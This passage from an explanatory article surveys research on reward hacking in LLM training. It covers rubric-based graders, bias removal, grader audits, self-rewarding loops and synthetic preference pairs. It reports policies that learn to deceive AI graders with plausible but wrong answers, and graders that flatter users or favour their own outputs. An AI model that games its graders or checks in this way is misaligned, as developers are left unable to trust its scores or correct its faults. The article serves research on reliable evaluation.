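By the expert's scores, the reasoning graders had solved the problem. Those scores rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps of training policies on the reasoning graders, and then very quickly. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it had learned to deceive the graders instead of writing good answers. They rewrote the expert's instructions several times but could not get it to catch these outputs.

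The same outputs also deceived OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. It served here as the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. In creative writing, the Llama policy won about 90% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which placed it above much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning grader that compared responses in pairs, scored 91% in creative writing and 86% on the hard prompts. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark, so this outcome depends on the starting model.

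The expert is also biased, and a grader that learns to imitate its reasoning probably inherits much of that bias. The policy can then raise both scores at once by exploiting the bias they share, so the "No" in the table means only that the expert's scores did not fall. This is an extreme case of the weakness of stand-in experiments, because the measured gap closes while a human reader would see it widen. For the same reason, model-judged benchmark results deserve less weight on their own, including the creative-writing gain that Weng and colleagues reported. Nothing suggests that their policy exploited its judge, but a high score cannot rule that out.

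### A grader that misreads the rubric and a rubric that leaves things out

A rubric makes it possible to divide the bias in two. Let $R$ be the score that a faultless reader would give by following the rubric to the letter. Then

$$B=(J-R)+(R-H).$$

$J-R$ is the grader's error in applying the rubric. $R-H$ is the difference between a perfectly applied rubric and what people value. A better grader reduces only $J-R$.

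In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older OpenAI model, as the grader, and another used gpt-oss-120b. Since no grader is faultless, they used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. On the model's responses before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both fields.

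Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the grader had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. Under GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting a criterion that a response had only partly met, in nearly the same proportions.

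The weak grader's errors also hurt results on HealthBench. The score of the policy trained with that grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end. Repeating the weak-grader medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies gave the same rise in wrong credits.

These results concern $J-R$. To examine $R-H$, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the medical policy trained with the stronger grader with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

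A plausible explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward responses for including content. In a sample of about 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain and only 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right. It is much easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid or get right" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and included more false claims. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but these have a similar imbalance (76% against 23%), so a rising HealthBench score does not rule out this kind of decline.

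This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the policy on rebalanced rubrics. The judgements without a rubric also come from models, and human patients or doctors might mind the extra length less. But the same models gave the opposite verdict without the rubric, so a weak grader can't be the explanation. In both fields, the runs with the weaker grader lost more than twice as much overall quality, which means the two parts of the bias add together.

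A real grader has many biases, so observing a run does not show which one caused a decline. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases to the reward. They add noise to the split above, so the grader's score is true quality plus bias plus noise. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second model detected a chosen feature, such as certain words or a fixed format. They tried four features on two datasets, one of instructions and one of health questions, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

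In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The three affected policies trained on instructions all followed instructions less well than the untrained model, scoring 23.7% to 27.3% on a benchmark, compared with 31.7%. Training without a bonus had raised the score to 33.3%. In the other two settings, the policy seems to have used the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

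The policies took between 68 and 478 steps to begin exploiting the bonus, depending on how the feature related to quality at the start. Exploitation began by step 116 when the feature was about as common in good responses as in bad ones, and after step 450 when the odds of finding it in a good response were only about half the odds in a bad one. This pattern comes from only six cases, but it matches the algebra. The average bias grows by $\eta\,[\mathrm{Var}(B)+\mathrm{Cov}(H,B)]$ per step, so a bias that initially correlates with quality grows faster. Policies may therefore be quickest to exploit biases that look harmless because good responses tend to have the features they reward.

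### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria each time the grader scores the responses to a prompt. The grader applies the same remaining criteria to all of those responses, so their scores stay comparable, and a new random selection is made at the next step.

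Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored the models' responses to prompts from benchmarks outside the training data. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest model on difficult HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in Sonnet could not cause these declines, because it would shift every score equally. They do not rule out a bias that changes with the trained model's style, which could cause them.

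The decline was slower with dropout. The table shows Sonnet's peak score for the 8-billion-parameter model over the whole run and the average over steps 400 to 600.

| | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

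Dropout's largest late gains at any model size were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, and even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16 points from its peak. Dropout raised the peaks in the table by at most 2.3 points, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would gain much less from dropout. However, recognising the peak requires a better judge than the grader.

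Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, and Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting. The 3-point gain in medicine came from that setting, the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped, which averaged 26.2% against 23.2% without dropout. A second run with the same settings averaged 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. The 7-point gain in science seems more reliable, since all three model sizes improved with dropout in that field.

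The mathematics of the method also suggests a delay more than a cure. If each criterion stays with probability $1-f$, a response's advantage (before division by the group's spread) is on average just $1-f$ times what it was, and the division cancels that factor. Dropout thus leaves the average direction of training more or less unchanged. What it adds is noise, with a variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k}^2,$$

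where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is how far the response's result on it lies from the group's average. The noise is greatest for a response that owes its advantage to a single heavy criterion and smallest for one that is slightly better on many. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of narrow shortcuts, but they treat it as an intuition and not as an established mechanism.

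Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a shortcut still raises the score if one copy remains. Dropping similar criteria together raised Sonnet's late average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two fields and three model sizes. But dropping more isn't always better, since at 60% the medical score fell below that of the run without dropout. No version of the method can supply what the rubric omits, because every subset of the rubric omits it too. The method can therefore reduce the harm from $J-R$ but can't correct $R-H$.

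### Removing known biases from the grader

Developers who know what a grader overrates can try to remove that preference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including the one then leading a standard leaderboard, and found systematic biases in all of them. When a correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average. When a user had suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, even though the test covered only questions that each model ranked correctly without the suggestion.

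Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can overshoot. An older model had this preference, and developers trained newer ones on data chosen to remove it. Several of the newer models favoured short answers instead, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues' method works on the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a response. They averaged the activations for responses with a feature, such as wordiness, and subtracted the average for similar responses without it. The difference gave them a direction that represents the feature. They then removed the activations' component along that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced biases related to length, expressed uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. With all three corrections applied, average accuracy on a general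 test of reward models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method failed on the bias toward agreeing with the user. Removing that direction also reduced agreement with users who were right, because the model's bias toward agreement overlaps with its ability to recognise correct answers. In the formula, part of this bias is tied to $H$, so removing it also removes some of the useful signal. A style bias also persisted. All five models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models, with correlations of about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 for individual ones. A grader with this bias could reward a policy for sounding like another model.

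Fein and colleagues tested the corrected graders by having them choose the best of 64 responses, but did not train a policy with them. On school mathematics, correcting for length raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Choosing from 64 responses puts much less pressure on a grader than hundreds of training steps do. During those steps, a policy can shift from exploiting a corrected bias to exploiting one that nobody has measured.

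### Auditing the grader before training

An audit could show which flaws are worth correcting first. The obvious approach is to list known weaknesses and see how often the grader falls for each one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that this covers only half of what matters. A flaw earns reward only if the policy produces the kind of response that triggers it, so they multiply the two rates:

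$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times \text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of those responses that the grader wrongly accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and that the grader wrongly accepts 60% of the time produces about six undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that the grader wrongly accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of responses produces fewer than one.

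Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, could identify the correct answers. They chose 14 kinds of worthless response already known to fool some graders. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these on its own, so they mixed them into its fine-tuning data at different rates. They then trained it against seven graders in 36 main runs of 300 steps each.

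Twelve of these runs led to exploitation, and in all twelve the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The grader's false-positive rate alone identified that flaw in six runs, and the policy's tendency alone in two. In six further runs, each with only two patterns chosen so that one of the two rates would mislead on its own, exposure identified the right flaw every time. The grader's general accuracy did not predict exploitation. One grader with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a related one with 93.3% was exploited in one.

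Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. With eight responses per problem, of which the grader accepts a share $q$, an accepted response receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

On hard problems, the graders accepted about a fifth of responses at first, which gives each accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two-thirds, which gives an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. A worthless response that the graders accept therefore has far more influence on hard problems, where genuine attempts usually fail. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

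In four runs, Lyu and colleagues also blocked one pattern with a rule, after recording which flaw they expected the policy to exploit instead. Their prediction was right in three of the runs. Blocking the flaw that the policy had exploited first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and then the policy exploited another. The runs were few and small, but they are direct evidence that correcting biases one at a time may achieve little.

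This kind of audit predicts the first flaw but not later ones. In several runs, a different pattern that the grader accepted more often eventually replaced the first. The audit also covers only patterns that someone has thought to list, whereas Liu and colleagues' policy arrived at its strategy during training. The false-positive rate was easy to measure because each problem had a known answer, but for a short story or a medical explanation, someone has to judge, independently of the grader, which high-scoring responses did not deserve their scores.

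## What happens when the grader is also trained by the loop?

The graders described so far stayed fixed while the policy changed. Some methods also train the grader. In the simplest of these, one model writes and grades the responses, so every update to the policy also updates the grader.

A fixed grader makes the same kinds of errors in every round, and a researcher can go back and measure them. Self-grading removes that fixed reference. In round $t$, the grader $G_t$ labels the data used to train the next model, which then serves as $G_{t+1}$, so each grader's errors become part of the next grader's training data.

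Suppose the grader gives $b_t$ undeserved points to stories with a dream in them, and each round changes this bias by a fixed proportion $g$:

$$b_{t+1}=(1+g)\,b_t.$$

After ten rounds, about a tenth of the bias remains if $g$ is −0.2, but the bias has grown about sixfold if $g$ is +0.2. Real biases don't follow such a neat rule, but the sign of $g$ matters a great deal. It could be negative because a model that becomes more capable in general may also become a better judge, or positive because a model that learns to write dreams into its stories may also start to give higher grades to stories that contain them. Nothing inside the loop favours a negative $g$, since none of the new labels comes from a reader who could object to the dreams.

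Around the time of *Constitutional AI*, commentators on AI alignment warned that fine-tuning a model on its own outputs could amplify any failures the original model had. Researchers working on older forms of self-training had long recognised this risk. The commentators conceded that experiments up to then had shown more benefit than harm.

### A model that grades itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a frozen reward model limits what a policy can learn, and that a grader which improves along with the policy would remove this limit.

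Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The resulting model, $M_1$, could both follow instructions and grade answers.

In each round of self-grading, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The current model wrote four responses to each prompt and graded each response three times on a five-point scale. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair, unless they tied. Training $M_1$ with DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced $M_2$, and training $M_2$ on 6,942 pairs from its own responses produced $M_3$.

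With GPT-4 as the judge, $M_2$ beat $M_1$ on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%, with the rest tied. $M_3$ beat $M_2$ by 47.7% to 12.5%. The researchers also compared responses to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written which. The sample was small and they had a stake in the result, but their judgments also favored later versions, which had a larger advantage over the fine-tuned baseline.

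More surprisingly, the model became better at grading, so $g$ was negative in the terms above. On held-out answers that people had ranked, $M_1$ ordered 78.7% of pairs as people did, $M_2$ 80.4% and $M_3$ 81.7%, although the model received no further grading examples after $M_1$. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its grading improved because it became better at following instructions, and grading is a form of instruction following.

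The improvement from self-grading was modest, however. Training on grading examples filtered by human rankings raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7% of pairs, and two rounds of self-grading added 3 points. The test also used answers written by people, while the model's own responses had more than doubled in average length by the last round. A grader can get better at ranking human answers while getting worse at ranking its own long ones.

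The loop was also short. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is ordinary fine-tuning, so only two used self-assigned grades. The loop was not entirely closed either, because an outside model, Claude 2, compared saved versions during training to decide when to stop. Win rates improved in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. The researchers take this as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. They call the results preliminary, expect the effect to level off, and leave open whether the model could learn to exploit its own grading.

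### Training the judge on its own judgements

In that experiment the grading improved only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta and two universities, set out to train it directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven responses to each prompt and judged each response 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers selected the response whose scores varied most. The same model then acted as a "meta-judge", comparing the judgements of that response in pairs and choosing the one that had applied the rubric more accurately. The best and worst judgements became a preference pair for training the model to judge, alongside the usual pairs for training it to write.

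With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds, while self-rewarding training with the same length control reached 35.5%.

The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. When two judgements gave a response different scores, it chose the more generous one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, it chose whichever judgement came first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second, even though the researchers had shown it each pair in both orders and reweighted the results to counter this order bias.

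The judge became more generous over two rounds of training. The average score it gave a fixed set of responses from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. A slight preference for generous judgements produced training pairs that taught the judge to be more generous, and because the same weights did the judging and the meta-judging, the preference itself probably grew stronger.

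Generous scoring matters because the scale has a maximum, and near it a good response and a better one receive nearly the same score. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that this saturation made further improvement hard to detect. The judge partly avoided this by giving scores such as 4.75, despite instructions to use whole numbers. The researchers stopped training the judge after the first two rounds and trained only the writer in the last two.

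Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last into the later rounds, probably because the model's responses had moved away from the human-written ones in the test, according to the paper. Agreement with GPT-4 held up better. On 170 GPT-4-labelled pairs, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, against 53.0% for the self-rewarding model. A sample of that size has a margin of error of more than 7 points either way.

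### A hidden check on school mathematics

Open-ended responses have no answer key, so neither experiment could measure how many of the model's high grades were mistaken. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a self-grading loop on problems that have an answer key, but did not use the key in the loop.

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and graded them from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer. Answers graded 0.5 or higher were accepted. An accepted and a rejected answer to the same problem formed a pair for DPO. A program separately compared final answers with the answer key, and its results never entered a prompt or the training data. Zhou calls this check a "hidden anchor".

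On 1,319 test problems, averaged over three runs, the share of answers the grader accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94. The share that were correct went from 0.21 to 0.20.

The relation between these numbers takes two lines to derive. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts) and $m$ the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that it rejects). The grader accepts correct answers that it doesn't reject by mistake, plus wrong answers that it accepts by mistake:

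$$p=a(1-m)+(1-a)f.$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p-a=(1-a)f-a\,m.$$

Before training, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was about 0.036, so the gap was $0.791\times0.651-0.209\times0.036\approx0.51$. After training, the gap averaged 0.74. Its maximum is $1-a$, here about 0.8, which it would reach if the grader accepted every answer.

When acceptance and correctness are each scored as 0 or 1, this is the gap whose growth we call drift. The headline figure of 0.74 overstates the loop's effect, because the grader was already accepting about two-thirds of wrong answers before the first update and drift added only 0.23.

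Zhou also tested whether the change lay in the answers or in the grader, by having the original, frozen grader assess wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the acceptance rate rose from 44% to 93%. Since the grader was unchanged, the wrong answers had become more convincing. Those that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before, so added length doesn't explain the change. They were tidily laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. The loop can therefore fail even without the kind of damage to the grader that Meta-Rewarding found.

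A control experiment used the same algorithm (DPO) and data but rewarded exact answers instead of the grader's verdicts. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between the grader's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. Training on the grader's verdicts raised the pass rate by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat, so DPO itself did not cause the gap to grow.

In the control, even a perfect reward improved accuracy by only three points, because Zhou had made the policy answer in a rigid format with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. With so little real improvement available, selection favored errors that the grader accepted. This resembles the late stage of training against a fixed grader, when answers differ little in quality but still differ in how much the grader's bias favors them. Yuan and colleagues' model, which had more room to improve, did improve.

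Zhou deliberately suppressed reasoning to keep accuracy low on a familiar task. According to the formula, this matters because a policy that is usually right produces few wrong answers for the grader to accept. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap after training was only about 0.1. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where accuracy was 0.89, the grader was slightly too strict. The danger is greatest for policies working near the limit of their ability, which is also where developers most want further training to help.

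Zhou extended the loop to five rounds, again with three runs. The pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy did not change significantly. The loop did not correct itself. It did not get much worse either, but it had little room to, because the grader already accepted nearly everything. A pass-or-fail grade therefore could not show whether drift would continue. A repeat with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both policy and grader gave mixed results. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed flat, and the other two runs showed no significant change. Whether a particular run goes wrong is partly luck, so one run without problems is only weak evidence that another would go well.

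### Would another grader have noticed?

The evidence that models favor their own work is mixed. If this bias were the fault in self-grading, a grader from another company would be an easy remedy. One difficulty in measuring this bias is that a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model could correctly prefer its own answers every time against a much weaker rival and still be labeled a narcissist.

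Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate self-preference from real differences in quality by comparing only answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of ten. Each model then judged pairs containing its own answer, in both orders, and the researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times. From this they subtracted the rate at which it chose a designated answer from pairs written by other models.

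Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%. Llama-3.2-3B appeared neutral only because it was a poor judge. Its choice almost always changed when the order of the answers changed.

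The subtraction also corrects for less than its designers hoped. The baseline counts each outside pair in both orders, so it corrects for judges whose verdicts depend on order, but not for a style preference that a judge's own answers happen to satisfy. This matters if the aim is to show that models recognise themselves. It matters less for training, because self-recognition and style preference both reward a policy for its existing habits.

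Other studies find a more consistent bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every one of them placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight. This result may differ from the 20-model study's because of the tasks, the models or the baseline, which here was the other judges' rankings. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that also used human labels, found that most judges overrated outputs from their own model or its family compared with both people and unrelated judges. For models that also process images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports favouritism in nine of the 12 pairings between different models built on Alibaba's Qwen, so a model from the same family is a poor choice of independent grader.

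Rubrics do not remove a judge's preference for its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures this preference with a ratio that equals 1 when there is no bias. On programming tasks, the ratio reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own.

In a self-grading loop, the model grades only its own responses, so self-preference does harm only if it is stronger for the model's most typical responses. Each round would then push the model further toward those responses and make its output somewhat less varied. Self-preference can also mislead developers directly when the same model helps decide whether the new version is better than a competitor's model.

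None of this explains Zhou's result, because independent graders also accepted the answers. The table shows how several graders judged answers from before and after self-grading in one run. "Discrimination" is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
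|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimous | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The last row shows an ensemble, which combines several graders' verdicts into one. Earlier research found that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it. Zhou used the strictest possible rule, rejecting an answer if any grader rejected it. The ensemble still accepted 55% of the wrong answers (65% on average over three runs), which was hardly better than Llama alone.

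Shared errors are one reason the panel accepted wrong answers. If the three graders had made mistakes independently, the panel's rate of accepting wrong answers would have been the product of their individual rates, which was 24% before training and 47% after. The actual rate was 44% before training and 55% after. So after training, most of the failure came from how often each grader accepted wrong answers, rather than from errors they shared.

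Zhou offers a simple model of why this happens. Let $s$ be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and $q_i(s)$ the probability that grader $i$ accepts it, which rises with $s$ for every grader. If the three graders have nothing else in common, they unanimously accept a wrong answer with probability $q_1q_2q_3$. With a bar marking the average over all wrong answers,

$$\overline{q_1q_2q_3}\;\ge\;\bar q_1\,\bar q_2\,\bar q_3.$$

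The panel usually does worse than independent graders would, and never better, because its members tend to accept the same plausible answers. Training also makes wrong answers more plausible. As $s$ rises, every $q_i$ approaches 1, and so does their product. The same holds for majority votes and for any other rule in which an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection.

Using the panel as the source of reward did not help. The policy learned to satisfy all three graders, and the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used to compute the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Liu and colleagues had found a similar transfer in open-ended writing, where their policy's outputs also deceived GPT-4.1. Agreement among several AI graders is therefore weak evidence of quality once a policy has trained against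 any of them.

### Committing to an answer first

The argument about ensembles assumes that every grader responds to how plausible an answer looks, which need not be true of a grader that works out its own answer first.

Zhou's standard prompt already told the grader to solve the problem independently. A stronger version told it to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain, but the grader still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made the grader write down its own answer before any comparison, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the grader could see the policy's answer throughout. The grader's own answers were correct 97% of the time.

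Zhou concludes that the grader could solve the problems, but that seeing the policy's answer distorted its reasoning. A grader that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems on its own, so its false-positive rate should have been at most about 7%. A false-positive rate of 71.9% is possible only if the policy's answer influenced what the grader wrote.

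Hiding the policy's answer completely worked equally well, and Zhou then used that version as the training reward. Across three runs the grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the gap did not appear. The method prevented the policy from learning to deceive the grader, but it gave the policy nothing to learn in that format, and accuracy did not improve.

The setting was unusually favourable to this remedy. The grader could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved 20%, so the grader in effect supplied an answer key. The remedy is weaker when the two are closer in ability. In a test on programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and Zhou kept one that the grader rated highly. With an 8-billion-parameter grader, committing first reduced the gap between the grader's pass rate and the true one from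 0.38 to 0.23. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model graded its own solutions, committing first raised the gap from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong.

Some of the benefit may also come from extra computation. The standard grader could write at most 256 tokens, while in the repeat with Gemma, the grader that solved problems blind had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning switched on. Zhou's comparison of the two prompts is evidence that the order of work matters, but it does not show how much each factor contributes.

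All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the main experiments used one training algorithm. The larger limit is that committing first works only when a program can compare final answers. A grader cannot write its own short story and then check whether the policy's story matches. Zhou suggests that the grader could commit to a rubric before reading the story, but leaves this to future work. That would stop a persuasive story from changing the criteria, but the grader would still be the one choosing them.

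### Refreshing the grader on checkable tasks

Several newer methods train the grader in a loop with the policy but keep the two as separate models. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists EvoRubrics, which trains a policy together with the model that writes its rubrics, and other methods that alternate between training a rubric writer and a judge. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic whose comments a writing model uses to revise its work. An AI judge rewards the critic if a comment identifies a real weakness and the revision fixes it. The critic's reward therefore depends on whether its comments improve the writing, but another model decides what counts as a weakness and a fix. If that judge stays fixed, the loop has a fixed reference again, but it also has all the problems of a fixed AI grader.

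Checkable tasks offer a reference that is not a model's opinion. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used them to train Kimi K2, a large open-weight model (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Kimi K2*). On tasks without checkable answers, such as writing a research report, the model acts as its own critic, according to Kimi's project page. A third-party summary, also called *Kimi K2*, describes the steps. The developers first fine-tuned the critic on open-source and in-house preference data. During training, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics, some of which human annotators wrote. The policy also attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the developers use these attempts to update the critic.

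The refresh addresses two weaknesses of self-grading. The critic learns from what the policy writes now, so it doesn't go stale as a frozen reward model does. It also receives information that the loop cannot alter. If the critic prefers a confident wrong proof to a hesitant correct one, the check will contradict that preference, however convincing the policy has become.

Whether this can anchor matters of taste depends on how much the critic's errors on the two kinds of task have in common. Its bias on stories can be split into a part that also affects its judgement of mathematics and a part that does not:

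$$B_{\text{story}}=B_{\text{shared}}+B_{\text{taste}}.$$

Checkable problems can reduce only the grading errors that also occur on them, though these could be a substantial share. A preference for the first response shown, for assertive wording or for length would produce errors in mathematics too, and correcting it there might correct it everywhere. Yuan and colleagues found that grading improved without new grading examples, which is modest evidence that skills carry over in this way. However, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* found limited improvement on responses that the model had not written itself, even when training targeted the judging directly.

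In Kimi K2's loop, taste comes from the critic's initial preference data and the rubrics that annotators wrote. Refreshing the critic on mathematics problems updates neither, and it can't reveal that the critic gives stories too much credit for dreams. The refresh might even add a bias. Proofs that spell out every step are usually more likely to be right, and a critic that has learned this may reward a story for explaining its theme. Ye and Benton's grading prompt describes an evaluator who dislikes that kind of explicit philosophising. A direct test would train one policy with a refreshed critic and another with a frozen one, then have people judge the stories without knowing which policy wrote them.

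## How can an unlimited supply of synthetic training pairs be checked?

Graders and policies learn from preference pairs, and language models can write and label these pairs for as long as a developer pays for computing time. People can read only a tiny fraction of them. The developer therefore has to choose which pairs people should read and work out what faults the unread ones could contain.

Developers make synthetic pairs in two ways. In the first, used in most of the experiments so far, a model writes two responses and an AI grader picks the better one, so the labels carry the grader's biases. In the second, developers fix the label in advance by deliberately making one response worse. These labels don't depend on a grader's preferences, but they are correct only if the altered response really is worse.

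### Building the label into the pair

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a grader on built-in labels alone, with no human preference judgements. They took instructions that people had typed to ChatGPT and kept 20,582 that called for reasoning. Mixtral, an open-weight model, answered each instruction normally. It then wrote a closely related instruction with a different meaning, and a good answer to that. This second answer became the loser for the original instruction. If the original asked for a hiking packing list, the loser might be an excellent list for a sailing trip.

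Wang and colleagues trained the grader, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on written judgements of these pairs. In the first round, Mixtral generated 15 judgements of each pair, with reasons. The researchers picked one at random from those that chose the intended winner, and discarded the pair if none did. In each round, they fine-tuned the original Llama model on the selected judgements, then used the result to judge the pairs in the next round.

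The table gives scores on RewardBench, a common test of whether a grader picks the better of two responses. All the graders started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The human labels come from HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 annotations.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4 |
| Synthetic pairs, one round | 83.9 |
| Synthetic pairs, five rounds | 88.3 |
| Human labels, one round | 85.6 |
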